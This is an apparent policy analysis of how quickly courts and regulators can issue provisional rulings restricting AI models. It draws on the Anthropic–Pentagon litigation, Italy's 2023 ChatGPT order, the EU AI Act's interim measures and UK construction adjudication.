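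The case also cleared up a technical question quickly. On 17 March, Under Secretary Emil Michael told the court it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic would alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk from future updates. By August nobody disputed that Anthropic has no access to Claude once it is running on the Pentagon's systems, as Lin recorded in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Having to answer an opponent's evidence seems to have removed a serious factual error within a week. That is encouraging for any procedure with a short deadline, though this error was unusually easy to expose.

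The D.C. Circuit (2026) refused to suspend the other designation and expressly did not consider who was right. It accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but called this a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". It weighed this against the burden of forcing the military to keep an unwanted AI supplier during an armed conflict. MeriTalk reported that, as a result, Anthropic was shut out of Pentagon contracts but could work with other agencies while the cases continued. Contractors could also use Claude, except in their work for the Pentagon.

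Both courts' final decisions matched their interim ones. This is weak evidence that fast rulings are accurate, because in each court the same judge or panel made both decisions. Judge Karen Henderson sat on the panel that refused the stay, but she dissented when it later ruled for the Pentagon. Her agreement on the interim balance of harms therefore had not committed her to siding with the Pentagon on the merits.

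#### What the final judgments decided

Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a hearing beforehand, and exceeded its powers under Section 3252. Officials wrote up the factual basis for the designation one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered it, and issued the designation two business days later. Lin objected that Hegseth had announced the conclusion before anyone assembled the reasons, and that the reasons changed during the lawsuit. She did not think speed alone made the designation unlawful.

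The D.C. Circuit majority reached the opposite result under the 2018 law, which has a broader definition of risk. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the judges held that a supplier's motives do not matter if it can manipulate a product to deny its function. Anthropic trains every new version of Claude, and the Pentagon needs new versions. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. The two courts therefore differed mostly over the legal definition of risk, which better technical evidence would not have settled.

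Henderson also thought the majority had misread the 2018 law. In her view, it did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

The courts also disagreed about whether the government could act first and hear Anthropic later. Lin found no urgency that justified skipping the hearing. The D.C. Circuit majority accepted that the Pentagon needed to move quickly. It added that any failure to give advance notice was harmless, because Anthropic received the supporting documents on 19 March and responded, and Hegseth refused to reconsider on 3 June. That reasoning would help a government defend an immediate hold on a model if it heard the developer soon afterwards. But Hegseth's refusal came three months after the designation, enough time for nearly two model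 releases at 2026 rates.

Neither case is over. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to agree to a rehearing because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a forecast. On 2 April the government appealed against Lin's injunction, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Lin's August judgment was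 still in effect on 25 September.

#### Would a court be fast enough for a release dispute?

If Anthropic had sued over the Fable suspension on 12 June and won an injunction just as quickly, the ruling would have come on 29 June, one day before the government lifted the controls. With the same seven-day delay, the injunction would have taken effect on 6 July. Final judgments at the pace of these two cases would have taken three or four release intervals.

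Lin could rule in 17 days partly because the evidence of motive was in social media posts, emails and a four-page memorandum, which judges are used to reading. A judge would find it harder to assess whether a set of filters can withstand a skilled attacker, and a court reviewing a government order would mainly consider whether the order was lawful. A developer facing such an order may well have the legal claim it needs for an injunction, but an outside evaluator who thinks a model is too dangerous to release usually would not.

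### Anthropic's proposed power to block

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes legislation, mainly for the US federal government. The proposed law would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would have to test for risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could make any of these worse. They would also have to publish the results and have an independent evaluator review their assessments.

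Anthropic firmly recommends fines for false statements and missing reports. On the power to stop a model it offers only a list of options, and says there is "much room for debate". One option is to let a government agency act when it finds any of four violations:

1. The developer has not completed and published the required reports and evaluations.
2. The evaluator was not independent enough or not qualified.
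3. The evaluator had too little time or access to do the job properly.
4. The developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found that its models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm even with their safeguards.

The agency could then seek fines, or a ban on deploying further covered models until the developer corrects the violation. In extreme cases it could seek limits on models already in use.

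The first three violations are procedural, and a neutral person could probably check them in days. Most real disputes would arise over the fourth. Under one of the optional limits, the agency could not act on its own view of the risk and would need a finding from the developer or the evaluator. Amazon's report on Fable could not have been the basis for action under that limit, because the framework's evaluators must have no financial interest in the developer and Amazon has one.

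This limit protects developers from a hostile agency, but it makes the choice of evaluator very important. Anthropic recognises that companies may look for a lenient one, and suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best at random in high-stakes cases. Another weakness is that a developer that reports a significant risk thereby commits a violation, so it has a reason to describe the risk as just below significant. The penalties for misleading statements would deter lies, but not optimistic judgement.

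Timing is also a problem because the framework does not make release wait for the evaluator's review. Developers would publish a full risk report at least every six months, and the evaluator would review the latest one. At one release every 49 days, a laboratory could release three or four models between reports. It would publish a shorter document, called a system card, for any significantly more capable model.

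The closest thing to a provisional ruling is among the safeguards against overreach. Anthropic suggests that the agency might have to sue to obtain any remedy, but that if a catastrophe were imminent, the law could permit either a fast-tracked lawsuit or "provisional remedies" that are "reversed after a set period if a court does not uphold them".

Like a regulator's emergency order, such a remedy would apparently come from the agency bringing the complaint rather than a neutral person. It would also lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it, so a developer could defeat it through delay if the court was slow. Anthropic does not say how long that period should be. If the court took as long as Lin took to issue the injunction, a 14-day limit would expire before the ruling, and a 30-day limit would have about two weeks left.

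Anthropic would be subject to these rules, so it has an interest in keeping the agency's powers narrow. But it is proposing that a government should be able to restrict its products, which goes beyond the stated scope of the executive order.

### Congress and opponents of a blocking power

The Center for American Progress also wants Congress to legislate. It would consider giving the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, review by the courts and perhaps a congressional override. These limits would apply whatever legal authority the president relied on, and would also cover open-weight models. In August it described two recently introduced bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address some of these issues. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters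 will have to reintroduce it.

The think tank's plan would let the president restrict a model, and courts or Congress would review the decision afterwards. Anthropic's court-enforcement option would require an agency to persuade a judge before restricting a model, except in emergencies. Both rely on ordinary courts to correct mistakes, and neither includes a technical expert who could decide a disputed test result within days.

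Others reject a power to block altogether. Their economic argument, which appears in official form in the executive order, is that the United States leads in AI because it refuses to burden developers with heavy regulation. There is also a political argument, that an administration could use the power to favour its allies. The Center for American Progress gives examples, although it supports a limited power to block. An administration could give the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the Democrats. It could also hold back one company's model while clearing a rival's, perhaps a rival in which the president's family had invested.

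The possibility of abuse is a good reason to distrust a broad power to block models, but a weaker reason for Congress to do nothing, because the administration has already taken a model off the market without a statute written for that purpose. To leave the government with no blocking power at all, Congress would also have to narrow the export-control law.

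## Europe: Italy's ChatGPT order and the Commission's interim measures

European regulators can restrict an AI product before they finish investigating it. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued an urgent order that kept ChatGPT out of the country for about four weeks. Since August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had a written power to keep a general-purpose AI model off the market while it investigates. The best guide to how fast the Commission might act is a competition case against Meta, in which an interim order took about six months.

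### Italy's urgent order

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT exposed some users' personal data and chat queries. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, began investigating after the press reported it, according to its *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). On 30 March its president, Pasquale Stanzione, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. He acted alone under an urgency rule, and the authority's panel of commissioners ratified the order on 8 April. The order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it and gave the company 20 days to respond. OpenAI blocked users in Italy.

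Italy's order was based on privacy law. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) reports four findings under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. OpenAI had not told people that it was collecting their data, had no proper legal basis for training on it, and provided inaccurate information through its service. It also had no way to keep out children under 13, who might see unsuitable answers. That last finding is the closest the order came to product safety. The case is therefore good evidence of how a fast order works in practice, but we can learn little from it about whether a regulator can quickly judge a model's dangerous abilities.

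OpenAI offered to meet on 3 April, spoke to the commissioners by video two days later, and then asked them to lift the order. On 11 April they published nine conditions in the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). OpenAI had to meet the first seven by 30 April:

1. Publish a notice explaining how it used people's data to train its models.
2. Let people in Italy object to its use of data about them that it had obtained from others.
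3. Let them correct false information about themselves, or have it deleted if correction was technically impossible.
4. Show users a privacy notice before they signed up or returned.
5. Stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and rely on consent or "legitimate interest" instead.
6. Let users object to that training if it chose legitimate interest.
7. Ask users in Italy for their age and turn away those who said they were minors.

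OpenAI could meet the other two requirements after ChatGPT was back in Italy. It had to run an information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May and submit a plan by 31 May for proper age checks, which had to start by 30 September.

ChatGPT returned on 28 April, 29 days after the order. OpenAI had extended some of the changes to users elsewhere in Europe and beyond, according to ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023). The Garante suspended the order rather than revoking it, and reserved the right to act again if OpenAI's changes proved inadequate.

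The Italian case went better than the Fable suspension in two ways. OpenAI had a public list of what it had to do, whereas Anthropic had to learn its requirements in private talks. The Garante also limited its order to people in Italy, so OpenAI could comply by blocking access from Italy, without working out anyone's nationality. But the Garante, like the Commerce Department, heard the developer's side only after its order had taken effect.

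Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) credits the order with real changes to a product that hundreds of millions of people used, including the privacy notice and the option to refuse the use of one's data for training. It overstates the changes by also listing an age verification system. By 30 April OpenAI only had to ask users their age, and Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* notes that the Garante was still asking for age verification after it let the service return.

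A developer that does not cooperate can stay banned for much longer. The Garante's ban on the Chinese service DeepSeek was still in force in March 2026, which the Cross-Border Data Forum attributes to the company's failure to engage with the GDPR. But DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models, so people in Italy could presumably still run a downloaded copy.

### The fine and its annulment

The Garante issued its urgent order 10 days after the bug, but took another 19 months to reach a final decision. It sent OpenAI formal charges on 26 January 2024, heard the company on 11 April and decided the case on 2 November. It published the decision on 20 December, as Chiara (2025) records, fining OpenAI €15 million and ordering it to run a six-month information campaign.

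The Garante found that OpenAI had not shown a legal basis for training, had not informed people properly, had no age checks at the time and had not reported the March 2023 breach to it. OpenAI had met the seven conditions required before ChatGPT could return to Italy, but the Garante also found that it had not carried out the information campaign, one of the two April 2023 conditions due after the return, and punished it for this. A regulator that lifts a hold before the developer has met every condition evidently gives up much of its leverage over the rest.

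OpenAI sued in Rome, which automatically suspended the campaign order. On 21 March 2025 the judge also suspended the fine, provided that OpenAI supplied a bank or insurance guarantee for the full €15 million. OpenAI had to obey the urgent order on the day it arrived, but it could postpone complying with the final decision by going to court.

The court annulled that decision on 18 March 2026. The judgment, Tribunale di Roma (2026), concerns only which country's authority had the right to decide. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company normally answers for cross-border data processing to the authority of the country where it has its main EU office. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it had no office in the EU, so each national authority could act for its own territory. On 15 February 2024, 20 days after the Garante sent its charges, the Irish authority formally recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary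 as its European base.

The Garante argued that this did not affect infringements that had already ended. It had kept those and sent the continuing ones to Ireland. Judge Damiana Colla found no legal basis for the distinction. She relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together. Under that opinion, a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless the first authority has already made its final decision. The Garante's approach would also have made a court examine the infringements in detail just to determine who could rule on them. Because this ground settled the case, Colla did not consider OpenAI's other nine.

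*Establish, Then Escape?*, an article summarised on the website AI-Regulation, criticises this reasoning. It argues that Ireland may have no power over conduct that ended before OpenAI had an office there, in which case nobody can punish it. It adds that DeepSeek, which about a dozen European authorities are investigating, could use Colla's reasoning to defeat all of those cases by opening an EU office and having it recognised shortly before the first decision. The incentive to delay is real, but Colla had some support from practice, since other authorities had already sent their OpenAI files to Ireland. The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* ends with the annulment and lists no appeal.

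The provisional and final results diverged, but the court did not find that the urgent order had been wrong. Colla ruled on the fine and the campaign, which OpenAI had challenged. She noted that the GDPR lets any national authority take provisional measures when people's rights urgently need protection, an exception that did not cover the fine. Because the annulment was about authority, it resembles a refusal of enforcement more than a reversal. Nobody has ruled on whether the 2023 order was a false hold. Cross-Border Data Forum thinks the privacy findings were hard to dispute, though it had doubts about the size of the fine.

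The Garante lost its authority because it was slow. By Colla's reasoning, the Irish recognition would have made no difference if the Garante had reached its final decision within the first ten and a half months. Authorities in Spain, Poland, France and Germany also opened investigations of ChatGPT in 2023, but as of March 2026 the Garante was the only authority in Europe to have reached a final GDPR decision about its launch. In practice, the four-week order settled the matter, and anyone designing a provisional ruling should expect that to happen often.

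### The Commission's power over general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act puts the Commission in charge of general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and are built into other companies' products. The Commission can test a model under Article 92. Under Article 93 it can ask the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and under Article 101 it can impose fines. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) adds the procedural detail. It came into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

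Article 5(3) of this regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens proceedings for a fine. It must meet two conditions:

- The matter is urgent because there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act covers.
- The Commission has made a prima facie finding that the Act has been infringed, meaning that the evidence points to an infringement at first sight, before a full investigation.

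The measures can include keeping the model off the EU market. To impose them, the Commission must identify both a danger and a rule that seems to have been broken. It could often find such a rule, because the Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. EU law would also require the Commission to give reasons for its decision, whereas Lutnick's letter about Fable contained none.

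A developer might challenge the Commission's power to impose interim measures. Parliament and the member states' governments passed the AI Act, but the Commission wrote the 2026 regulation alone, under clauses that let it set detailed arrangements for evaluations and fines. The developer could argue that an urgent ban goes well beyond a detailed arrangement. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already lets it ask for a model's withdrawal, and that an interim measure only does this faster. It is hard to say which argument would win, and it would be better to settle the question before a real ban is challenged in court.

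The Commission's powers to gather evidence are much clearer. It can require access to a model's weights, source code and the systems it runs on, up to the full access that the developer's own staff have. It can also make the developer switch off logging so that the developer cannot watch the tests.

Independent experts can do the testing. Before appointing one, the Commission must consider whether the expert shares ownership or staff with a developer, and any contracts between the two in at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to an expert it considers unqualified or biased, but the Commission decides whether to end the appointment. Experts evaluate the model on the Commission's behalf but cannot decide what happens to it. Article 5(3) does not require the Commission to consult an expert before ordering an interim measure.

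### Safeguards for fines and for interim measures

The regulation protects a developer facing a fine much better than one whose model the Commission wants to hold back.

| What the regulation provides | Before a fine | Before an interim measure |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary findings sent to the developer | Required | Not mentioned |
| Time to reply in writing | At least 21 days | No period set |
| Access to the Commission's file | After the preliminary findings | Not mentioned |
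| Date on which the measure ends | Not applicable | None set |

Before the Commission fines a developer, the developer's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the Commission's documents without redactions if they agree to keep them confidential. The developer can reply in up to 50 pages, plus annexes. These safeguards depend on the preliminary findings that must come before a fine, so they do not extend to interim measures.

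The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights would still give a developer the general right to a hearing before an authority takes a measure against it. The regulation does not specify how that would work in an emergency. A court might consider a few days to respond sufficient in some cases but not in others.

There is a good reason to leave out the 21-day wait: it would delay an urgent order by 43% of the 49-day median gap between releases. But the Commission could have provided for a shorter hearing, or a full one soon after the order, and it did neither. The lack of an end date is arguably worse. Anthropic's proposal for the United States would cancel a provisional remedy after a set period unless a court upheld it, whereas a Commission order could by default outlast the model's commercial life.

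The developer could ask the EU courts to annul the order. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2026) explains in a note that a court will annul an act that is contrary to EU law, and that the losing side can then appeal on points of law. The note accompanied a ruling partly in Meta's favour on the Commission's decision to place its Marketplace service under special rules for large platforms. Suing does not suspend a Commission decision, so a developer that wanted its model back in use before judgment would have to ask the court separately for a suspension.

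It is unclear whether the Commission has used Article 5(3). The power is less than four months old, and the regulation does not require the Commission to publish interim measures.

### How long an interim order took in the WhatsApp case

The Commission's competition case against Meta, which owns WhatsApp, shows how the Commission handles an urgent dispute in a market it considers fast-moving, although the case was not about whether a model was safe. On 15 October 2025 Meta changed the terms of its WhatsApp software for businesses to ban rival AI assistants, such as ChatGPT and Perplexity. The Commission opened an investigation in December, and the ban took full effect on 15 January 2026.

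To order interim measures under competition law, the Commission needs a prima facie infringement and an urgent risk of "serious and irreparable" harm to competition. The AI Act regulation requires only a risk of serious damage, which is easier to satisfy on paper. In February the Commission sent Meta a statement of objections, the formal document that sets out its case, on why such measures might be necessary. Meta let its rivals back onto WhatsApp on 4 March, for a fee. The Commission thought the fee amounted to another ban and sent a second statement on 15 April, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Meta Faces Risk of EU Restrictions Over WhatsApp AI Concern* (2026). In May Meta offered a month of free access, according to Hancock's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*.

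The order of 9 June gave Meta five working days to restore free access on the old terms, with fines of up to 10% of annual turnover if it disobeyed, according to the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026). It came about six months after the investigation opened and nearly five months after the ban took full effect.

The Garante had needed 10 days. The Commission took longer largely because it heard Meta twice before acting. Meta also changed its terms while the Commission was working, so the Commission had to assess the new ones. Meta may have been trying to settle the matter, but an AI developer could cause the same delay by adjusting its filters every few weeks. In a real emergency the Commission would presumably move faster under Article 5(3), which does not require a statement of objections.

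*EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026) quotes a statement in which Meta accused the Commission of "regulatory overreach". Meta objected that OpenAI and other very large companies would get for free a product that many European firms pay for. According to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, the Commission's full decision, published on 20 October, rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified the ban and that paid access was good enough.

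In *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026), the competition commissioner, Teresa Ribera, defended the order as a return to what Meta had been doing voluntarily until January. She said that without it, the market might have tipped before the investigation ended. The order will last until the investigation ends, or until June 2029 at the latest. The European Commission's *Commission notifies Meta of possible interim measures* (2026) states that interim measures do not prejudge the final findings. But three years is a long time in the market Ribera described, and by 2029 the order may well have determined which companies compete in it.

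Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August, and Slaughter and May, the law firm advising Meta, confirms the filing. Ferrari and Hirst (2026), in *Meta appeals EU interim antitrust order targeting WhatsApp*, expect the case to test a power that the Commission rarely uses. It is unclear whether Meta also asked the court to suspend the order during the appeal.

There are few precedents. Houthoff's *A rare show of force* (2026) mentions two earlier interim orders, against the data company IMS Health in 2001 and the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019. Steptoe's *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants* reports that an EU court suspended the IMS Health order within months and that the Commission later withdrew it. EU judges can therefore stop an interim order fairly quickly when they have serious doubts about it, though a single suspension is limited evidence.

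### The investigator also decides

In each of these procedures, the body that investigates the company also makes the interim ruling. Stanzione signed the urgent order against ChatGPT and then presented the case to his fellow commissioners when they set the terms for lifting it. The Garante then judged whether OpenAI had met those terms, and later fined the company. The Commission wrote the objections to Meta's policy and then ruled on Meta's answers. Under the AI Act, the Commission would choose the experts, decide whether their findings pointed to an infringement, and order the model off the market.

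This arrangement is practical because the officials already know the evidence and can check whether the company is doing what they asked. But a company that thinks the regulator has made a mistake must first persuade the same officials, and by the time a court hears the case, the dispute may no longer matter. In British construction disputes, by contrast, the parties agree on an adjudicator or an outside body nominates one.

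A regulator can also ask a judge for an urgent order. In August 2024, Ireland's data protection authority asked the Irish High Court to stop X, the social network, from using Europeans' public posts to train the Grok chatbot. X agreed to stop permanently, and the case ended in September. The authority got a lasting result in about a month without ruling on its own complaint, but because X agreed, the judge did not have to decide whether the complaint was right.

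## How construction adjudication works in the United Kingdom

The Housing Grants, Construction and Regeneration Act 1996, which took effect in May 1998, gave either party to a construction contract the right to a provisional ruling from an adjudicator within 28 days. Judges have enforced rulings that both sides agreed were mistaken. They refuse to enforce a ruling only if the adjudicator lacked authority or acted seriously unfairly.

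### The problem of unpaid subcontractors

On a large project the client pays a main contractor, which hires subcontractors for jobs such as groundworks or heating. Before 1998, when two of these firms disagreed about a payment, the one that owed the money generally kept it until the dispute was over. Mr Justice Jackson described this problem in *Carillion Construction Limited v Devonport Royal Dockyard* (2005), a Technology and Construction Court judgment, and traced the Housing Grants, Construction and Regeneration Act 1996 to several reports, including Sir Michael Latham's *Constructing the Team* (1994).

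Many subcontracts sent disputes to arbitration but did not let the arbitration begin until the main works were complete, so a firm that dug the foundations of a shopping centre might have to wait years until the whole centre was built. Under a recent ruling in a shipping case, it could not ask a court for a quick judgment on a sum that the main contractor had no arguable reason to withhold. The subcontractor had already paid its own workers and suppliers, and could go bankrupt before anyone heard its case. A main contractor that knew this was in a strong position to offer less than it owed.

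Some standard subcontracts had provided for an adjudicator since the 1970s, according to i-law's *Adjudication in Construction Law*. The 1996 Act made adjudication a right. If a construction contract lacks the required terms, default rules called the Scheme become part of it, so a main contractor cannot avoid adjudication by leaving those terms out.

### The procedure and its deadlines

Section 108 of the *Housing Grants, Construction and Regeneration Act 1996* sets the main deadlines, and *The Scheme for Construction Contracts (England and Wales) Regulations 1998* fills in the details for contracts that use the default rules. The usual steps are:

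1. The party with the complaint, called the referring party, sends the other side a notice. It briefly describes the dispute and what the adjudicator should order. A party can do this at any time.
2. The parties agree on an adjudicator or use one named in the contract. Otherwise the referring party asks a nominating body, such as the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors, which has five days to choose someone.
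3. Within seven days of the notice, the referring party sends its full case and supporting documents to the adjudicator, with copies to the other side. This is the referral, and it starts the 28-day clock.
4. The other side responds, usually within seven days, according to Trowers & Hamlins' *Construction adjudication guide*. More rounds of written argument may follow.
5. The adjudicator decides within 28 days of the referral. The referring party alone can allow another 14 days, but any longer extension needs both sides' consent.
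6. The loser complies as soon as the decision arrives, unless the adjudicator sets a later date.

Few contracts name an adjudicator, but parties increasingly agree on one once a dispute has begun, as the barrister Philip Boulding notes in *Construction Adjudication in the UK 25 Years On*. Under the Scheme, the adjudicator must be an individual, cannot work for either party, and must declare any interest in the dispute. A party cannot stop the process merely by objecting to the choice of adjudicator.

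Adjudicators can gather evidence themselves by demanding documents, questioning people, visiting the site, arranging tests or appointing experts. If one side refuses to cooperate, they can continue without it and draw conclusions from the refusal. Most adjudicators decide on the documents, and hearings with live witnesses are fairly rare. Adjudicators must give reasons if a party asks, and the parties cannot sue them for mistakes made in good faith. If an adjudicator misses the deadline, either party may start again with someone else.

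Since 2011, contracts have also had to let adjudicators correct accidental clerical or typographical errors in their decisions. This "slip rule" does not let them change their minds about the dispute.

An adjudicator cannot force the loser to pay. Parliament did not provide a way to enforce decisions, as 39 Essex Chambers' *Curveballs in Construction* (2025) points out, so the Technology and Construction Court, a specialist part of the High Court, developed its own fast procedure. The winner sues for the money and at the same time asks for summary judgment, which is judgment without a full trial when the defendant has no real defence. A judge sets the timetable within three days. The hearing usually takes place within 28 days of that, according to Building's *The steps you need to take to enforce an adjudicator's decision*. The procedure is now routine enough that the court's guide for litigants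 includes a draft timetable order (Technology and Construction Court, 2026). In Scotland, judges who do not rule immediately aim to rule within 28 days, under the Scottish Courts and Tribunals Service's *Guidance by the Commercial Judges on the Enforcement of Adjudication Awards* (2019).

A "28-day" ruling can therefore arrive 35 days after the notice. If the losing party refuses to comply, getting it before a judge can take about another month. The total is then roughly 66 days, longer than the 49-day median gap between a leading AI laboratory's releases. However, the decision is legally binding from the day it is made, so the extra month matters only if the losing party disobeys.

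Either side can later take the same dispute to court, or to arbitration if the contract provides for it. The judge or arbitrator decides it afresh and need not defer to the adjudicator. The parties can also agree to treat the adjudicator's decision as final, and Jackson noted that many parties used it as the basis of a settlement.

### A £10 million dispute on this timetable

The *Carillion* case is a good test of the procedure because it involved far more money than the unpaid bills Parliament mainly had in mind. Carillion had rebuilt a dock at Devonport where the Royal Navy refits nuclear submarines. By the time it finished in August 2002, the dockyard company had paid it £110 million. Carillion said it was owed about £12 million more.

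| Date in 2005 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 4 January | Carillion gives notice |
| 5 January | Gwyn Owen, a civil engineer, becomes adjudicator |
| 6 January | Carillion refers the dispute in a 67-page document |
| 21 January | Devonport responds in 75 pages |
| 28 January | Carillion replies in 56 pages |
| 11 February | Devonport answers in another 76 pages |
| 17 March | Owen orders Devonport to pay £10.6 million plus VAT within seven days |
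| 4 April | Devonport, which has not paid, and Carillion both go to court |
| 20–21 April | Jackson hears the case |
| 26 April | Jackson upholds Owen's decision |

Owen took 70 days from the referral to reach his decision, including 42 days of extensions. He had 29 large files of evidence to read, and when a planned hearing did not go ahead, he told each side to summarise its case in four pages. His fees and expenses came to £26,083 plus VAT. Jackson then ruled 22 days after the court case began. The whole process took 16 weeks, which is quick for a dispute of this size but more than twice the typical interval between AI model releases.

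### Why judges enforce a decision that may be wrong

The first judgment on adjudication under the Act was the Technology and Construction Court's *Macob Civil Engineering Ltd v. Morrison Construction Ltd* (1999). An adjudicator had told Morrison, the main contractor on a retail development in Wales, to pay its groundworks subcontractor about £302,000. Morrison had given notice that it would withhold the money, but the adjudicator could not tell what payment dates the two firms had agreed, so he applied the default dates. Under those dates, Morrison's notice was too late.

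Morrison argued that the adjudicator had acted unfairly by not letting it comment on this step first, and that an unfair decision was not a "decision" in the sense that Parliament meant. It said it therefore did not have to pay until an arbitrator had ruled on whether the decision was valid.

Mr Justice Dyson rejected this, mainly because losers in other cases could then keep the money just by alleging unfairness, which is easy to do. He thought Morrison's allegation was hopeless. Parliament had set a timetable that many people would call unreasonably tight. It must have known that some results would be unjust, but it still made the decisions binding for the time being. Dyson gave judgment 37 days after the adjudicator's decision.

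He also drew a cautious comparison with public law. In an earlier case, a man who had built without planning permission was prosecuted for ignoring an official notice. He argued that the planners had issued it in bad faith. The House of Lords held that the notice had legal effect until a court set it aside, so he was guilty even if his complaint was justified. Legislators could evidently give a provisional ruling on an AI model the same force, though the planning notice came from a public authority, not a neutral third person.

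When Devonport tried to appeal in *Carillion*, Lord Justice Chadwick said that the need for the right answer had been "subordinated to the need to have an answer quickly", as quoted in Fenwick Elliott's *Carillion Construction Limited -v- Devonport Royal Dockyard Ltd*. A party that loses should nearly always pay first and then sue if it still thinks it was right. Chadwick warned that a dissatisfied party in a complex case could always find some mistake in the adjudicator's reasons and call it unfairness or a lack of authority. The Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal on everything except the adjudicator's power to award interest, according to Building Law Monthly's *Adjudication, Grounds of Challenge and the Power to Award Interest*.

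This policy is also practical, because a judge would often have to hear all the evidence to find out whether an adjudicator was wrong, and the enforcement hearing would become the trial that adjudication was supposed to postpone. This argument is weaker when nobody disputes the mistake, as in the Court of Appeal case *Bouygues (UK) Ltd v Dahl-Jensen (UK) Ltd* (2000).

### The Bouygues mistake

Bouygues was the main contractor on a building project and Dahl-Jensen was its mechanical subcontractor. Bouygues became dissatisfied, ended the subcontract and had others finish the work. Each firm then claimed money from the other, and the adjudicator, William Gard, dealt with both claims together.

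The subcontract let Bouygues, the main contractor, hold back 5% of the price until a later stage of the project. This retention gave it some security against bad work. The retention was not yet due, but Gard based his calculation on the full price. The table compares his figures with Bouygues's proposed correction.

| Thousands of pounds | Gard's decision | Bouygues' correction |
|---|---:|---:|
| Value of the contract work | 7,240 | 7,240 |
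| Less damages owed to Bouygues | −647 | −647 |
| Plus extra work and damages owed to Dahl-Jensen | +387 | +387 |
| Less 5% retention, not yet due | none | −349 |
| Less what Bouygues had already paid | −6,772 | −6,772 |
| Balance owed to Dahl-Jensen | 208 | −141 |

Gard ordered Bouygues to pay £208,000 when, by Bouygues's own calculation, it should have received £141,000. That figure may have been slightly too low, because Bouygues took 5% of a total that included damages. If it had taken 5% of the contract work alone, it would have been owed about £154,000.

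Bouygues immediately asked Gard to correct this as a slip. He refused, saying the figures were what he had intended and contained no clerical error. The modern slip rule would probably not have helped Bouygues either, because Gard had misunderstood which total to use rather than copied a figure incorrectly.

The Court of Appeal held that the decision was binding. It used a test from cases about expert valuers, under which an expert's decision is binding if it answers the right question, even in the wrong way, but not if it answers the wrong question. For example, an accountant's valuation of a block of shares is binding even if it is too low, but not if the accountant valued the wrong block.

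Bouygues argued that Gard had released the retention without being asked to. The judges disagreed because he had never considered releasing it. The parties had asked him whether Bouygues had paid too much or too little, and he had answered that question but got the answer wrong.

However, the judges did not make Bouygues pay, because Dahl-Jensen was in liquidation and a liquidator was selling its assets to pay its creditors. Any payment would have been shared among those creditors, so Bouygues would have got back only a fraction if it later proved that it was the one owed money. Insolvency law also required the two firms' claims to be set against each other. Chadwick thought there was a compelling reason to refuse summary judgment in such a case. But Bouygues' lawyers had not raised the point, so the court dismissed the appeal and suspended payment instead.

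Courts have since allowed a narrow exception for obvious mistakes. The law firm Walker Morris explains that the losing party can sometimes ask the court to declare that the adjudicator got a point wrong, and have this considered at the enforcement hearing. The point must be short and self-contained and need no witnesses, the error must be clear, and it must be unconscionable for the court to ignore it. Gard's arithmetic error might well qualify, but most disputed findings of fact would not.

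### When a court will refuse

A court will refuse enforcement if the adjudicator lacked jurisdiction (legal authority) over the dispute. In *Pegram Shopfitters v Tally Weijl* (2003), the Court of Appeal refused summary judgment because the parties had arguably never made a construction contract. An adjudicator also lacks jurisdiction over questions that nobody referred or a dispute that another adjudicator has already decided. Carillion had lost the benefit of an entire earlier adjudication against Devonport because the court held that the adjudicator had no jurisdiction.

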